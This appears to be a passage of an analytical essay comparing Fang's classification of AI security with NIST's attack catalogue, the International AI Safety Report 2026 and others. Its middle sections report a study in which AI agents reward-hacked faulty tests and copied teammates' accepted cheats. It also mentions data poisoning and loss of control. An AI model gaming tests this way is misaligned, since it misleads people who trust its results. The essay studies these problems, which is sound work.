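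The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse includes cyberattacks, which are enabling in Fang's scheme. It also includes fraud, manipulation and help with biological and chemical weapons, which are harder to place. Fang's derivation suggests the enabling class, because people use AI as a tool. But Gu and colleagues describe the book's chapter on that class as being about "AI for cyberspace security", and a biological weapon seems to fit the derivative class because it harms people rather than computers.

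The best comparison for the intrinsic class is NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It first separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make its output wrong, extract private information or, with generative AI, get around the restrictions on its use.

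The same method can therefore appear under several goals. Data poisoning comes under both availability and integrity, because an attacker can use it to ruin a model's overall performance or to cause one particular error. Gu and colleagues sort by the weak part of the system, so they put poisoning under data. Their arrangement is more convenient for a developer deciding which part to inspect, while NIST's is more convenient for someone predicting what an attacker might do next.

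Nearly everything in NIST's catalogue would fit into Fang's intrinsic class, but his class is wider. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. They do list "misaligned outputs", but as something an attacker causes.

Derivative security has no equivalent in either NIST document. Megas and colleagues refer to a separate NIST framework for the responsible use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides derivative harms between two categories, systemic risks and malfunctions. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include lost jobs and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on it. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people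 have no clear way to regain it.

A malfunction in this sense includes both the fault and the harm, which Fang separates. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a patient falls ill, the case fits into one of the *Report*'s categories but spans two of Fang's. The *Report* also describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, which claims less than Fang's derivation, which should leave no gaps. One gap in the *Report* is that attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, have no section of their own among its risks.

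| Problem, with Fang's class | Lin and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Vassilev and colleagues | Megas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defender uses AI to protect a network (enabling) | No match | No match | No match | Defend |
| A criminal uses AI to attack a network (enabling) | Security | Misuse | No match | Thwart |
| An attacker poisons a model's training data (intrinsic) | Security | No separate class | Availability or integrity | Secure |
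| A chatbot makes up a fact (intrinsic) | Safety | Malfunction | Excluded | No clear match |
| A robot injures a worker by accident (derivative) | Safety | Malfunction | Excluded | No match |
| AI takes over many people's jobs (derivative) | Safety, if it counts as harm | Systemic risk | Excluded | No match |

### Sorting by role and harm, or by intent

Fang classifies cases by what part AI plays and what suffers the harm, while Lin and colleagues classify them by whether anyone meant to cause it, so the same cases can be grouped differently. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that misreads an X-ray because of a blemish in the image, which they count as a safety problem. In another of their examples, an attacker corrupts the training data to distort diagnoses, which they count as a security problem. Both are intrinsic in Fang's classification because the weakness is in the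 AI system.

Fang's question is often easier to answer at first. A hospital whose system starts misreading X-rays may not know for weeks whether somebody tampered with the data, but it knows that the system is faulty and that patients are at risk. The hospital does not learn from Fang's classes whether to expect an opponent who will adapt to the repair. It can find this out by asking about intent as a second step, as Fang and his co-authors do when they separate spontaneous from induced risks. The two principles are therefore compatible.

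Sorting by intent becomes harder when an AI system breaks a rule on its own. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries: hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. Their definitions do not clearly cover a case in which no person intends harm but the system appears to choose a forbidden action.

### An agent that cheats although nobody attacks it

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes such a case. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. For example, a test might expect 7 as the largest number in the list 3, 9, 7. A correct program returns 9 and fails, but an agent can cheat by writing a program that returns 7 for this particular list.

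The instructions forbade this kind of cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either do that or submit correct code that failed the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. In the first round the record was empty, so there was no cheat to copy, yet 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. The reason was a one-sentence promise in the team instructions to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When 68 agents working alone got the same promise, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such promise.

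In the later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All these agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other models behaved differently. In a test with an accepted cheat already in the record, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Most of the other experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A planted cheater is somewhat like an attacker, so the first-round result is better evidence of what happens without an attacker. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the rates may be very different in ordinary work.

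### Is misalignment intrinsic, derivative or both?

Most Western schemes have an obvious place for this cheating. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem, and NIST's catalogue of attacks excludes it because there is no adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses models that find loopholes in tests as part of loss of control, which it classes as a malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats reward hacking as a problem of control, and describes it as a leading concern among people who design tests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a common division into misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Fang's scheme has no separate class for misalignment, so it has to go into one or more of the existing three.

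The argument for classing misalignment as intrinsic is that the tendency to cheat belongs to the model. When given the same kind of task and able to see a cheat that had been accepted, one model cheated nearly every time and another never did. Gu and colleagues define a weakness in the model as intrinsic, even without an attacker. The cheating in the experiments also harmed nobody, since no customer was waiting for the software. If misalignment were purely derivative, there would have been no problem to classify until someone was harmed.

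The argument for classing misalignment as derivative is that it is a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want, so an engineer cannot find it by examining the model alone. Nothing in these agents was broken in the ordinary sense, and writing code that satisfies a faulty test takes some skill. The model was the same whether it worked alone or in a team, but one sentence in its instructions made it cheat far more often. Several remedies were also outside the model. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note also mentioned that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Fang himself puts machines that get out of control, and the safety hoop, under derivative security.

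But the influence of the surroundings is weaker evidence than it seems. A sticker on a road sign is also outside the car's vision model and doesn't change it, yet Gu and colleagues would still place the weakness in the model. A better reason to use the derivative class is the harm that cheating could do, for example to a clinic that relies on software that passed its tests but calculates the wrong doses.

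The most convincing answer is therefore that cheating belongs to both classes. The tendency to cheat is an intrinsic problem, which a developer can reduce by training the model differently, while the resulting damage is a derivative problem, which the company that uses the agents can reduce with better checks. As in the road-sign case, the classes apply to the separate problems within an event, not to the whole event. The experiments also suggest that neither different training nor better checks would be enough alone. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

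Even with this answer, Fang's division between intrinsic and derivative is hard to apply to teams of agents, because it depends on what counts as inside the AI system. If the system is a single model, the shared record is part of its surroundings, and an agent that leads its teammates to cheat causes a derivative problem because the harm falls outside the model. The spread of cheating is instead an intrinsic weakness if the system is the whole team, since the record is then part of how the system operates. A developer who sells the model and a company that runs the team could draw the line in different places, and each could leave the problem to the other.

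### Whose security counts?

A critic could object that Fang's outlook affects what counts as harm in his scheme. Derivative security covers harm to society, and someone has to decide what that includes. A person with Fang's background in internet censorship might regard an AI system that helps people criticise the government as a danger in itself. Official Chinese texts give some grounds for this worry, since the 2018 white paper listed online censorship among the security applications of AI.

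The three classes do not themselves require this view. Suppose a government uses AI to delete posts about a strike. An official may call this enabling security, because AI helps defend public order. A worker whose post disappears may call it a derivative harm, because AI has taken away a means of speaking to others. Both can use Fang's terms while disagreeing about whose interests deserve protection, a question the scheme leaves to whoever applies it.

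Defenders of Fang can also reply that Western institutions build national security into their terms. Kyle called it "a driving principle" of Britain's approach to AI when he explained the institute's new name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticises that change. It interprets the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government is turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, and argues that the cyber vulnerabilities of such systems create significant risks, including to national security itself.

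This reply shows that China is not alone in its concern with state security, but that does not make the concern harmless. The British government took bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's focus, which may lead the institute to overlook some harms, although Kyle assigned work on bias to other parts of the ministry. The Chinese white paper, by contrast, brought the control of speech into security, which may lead officials to treat speech as a harm.

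Sorting by intent has the same problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as malicious. If a dissident rewords a post to get it past an AI filter, the filter's operator may treat this as an attack on the system, while the dissident's readers may see nothing wrong with it.
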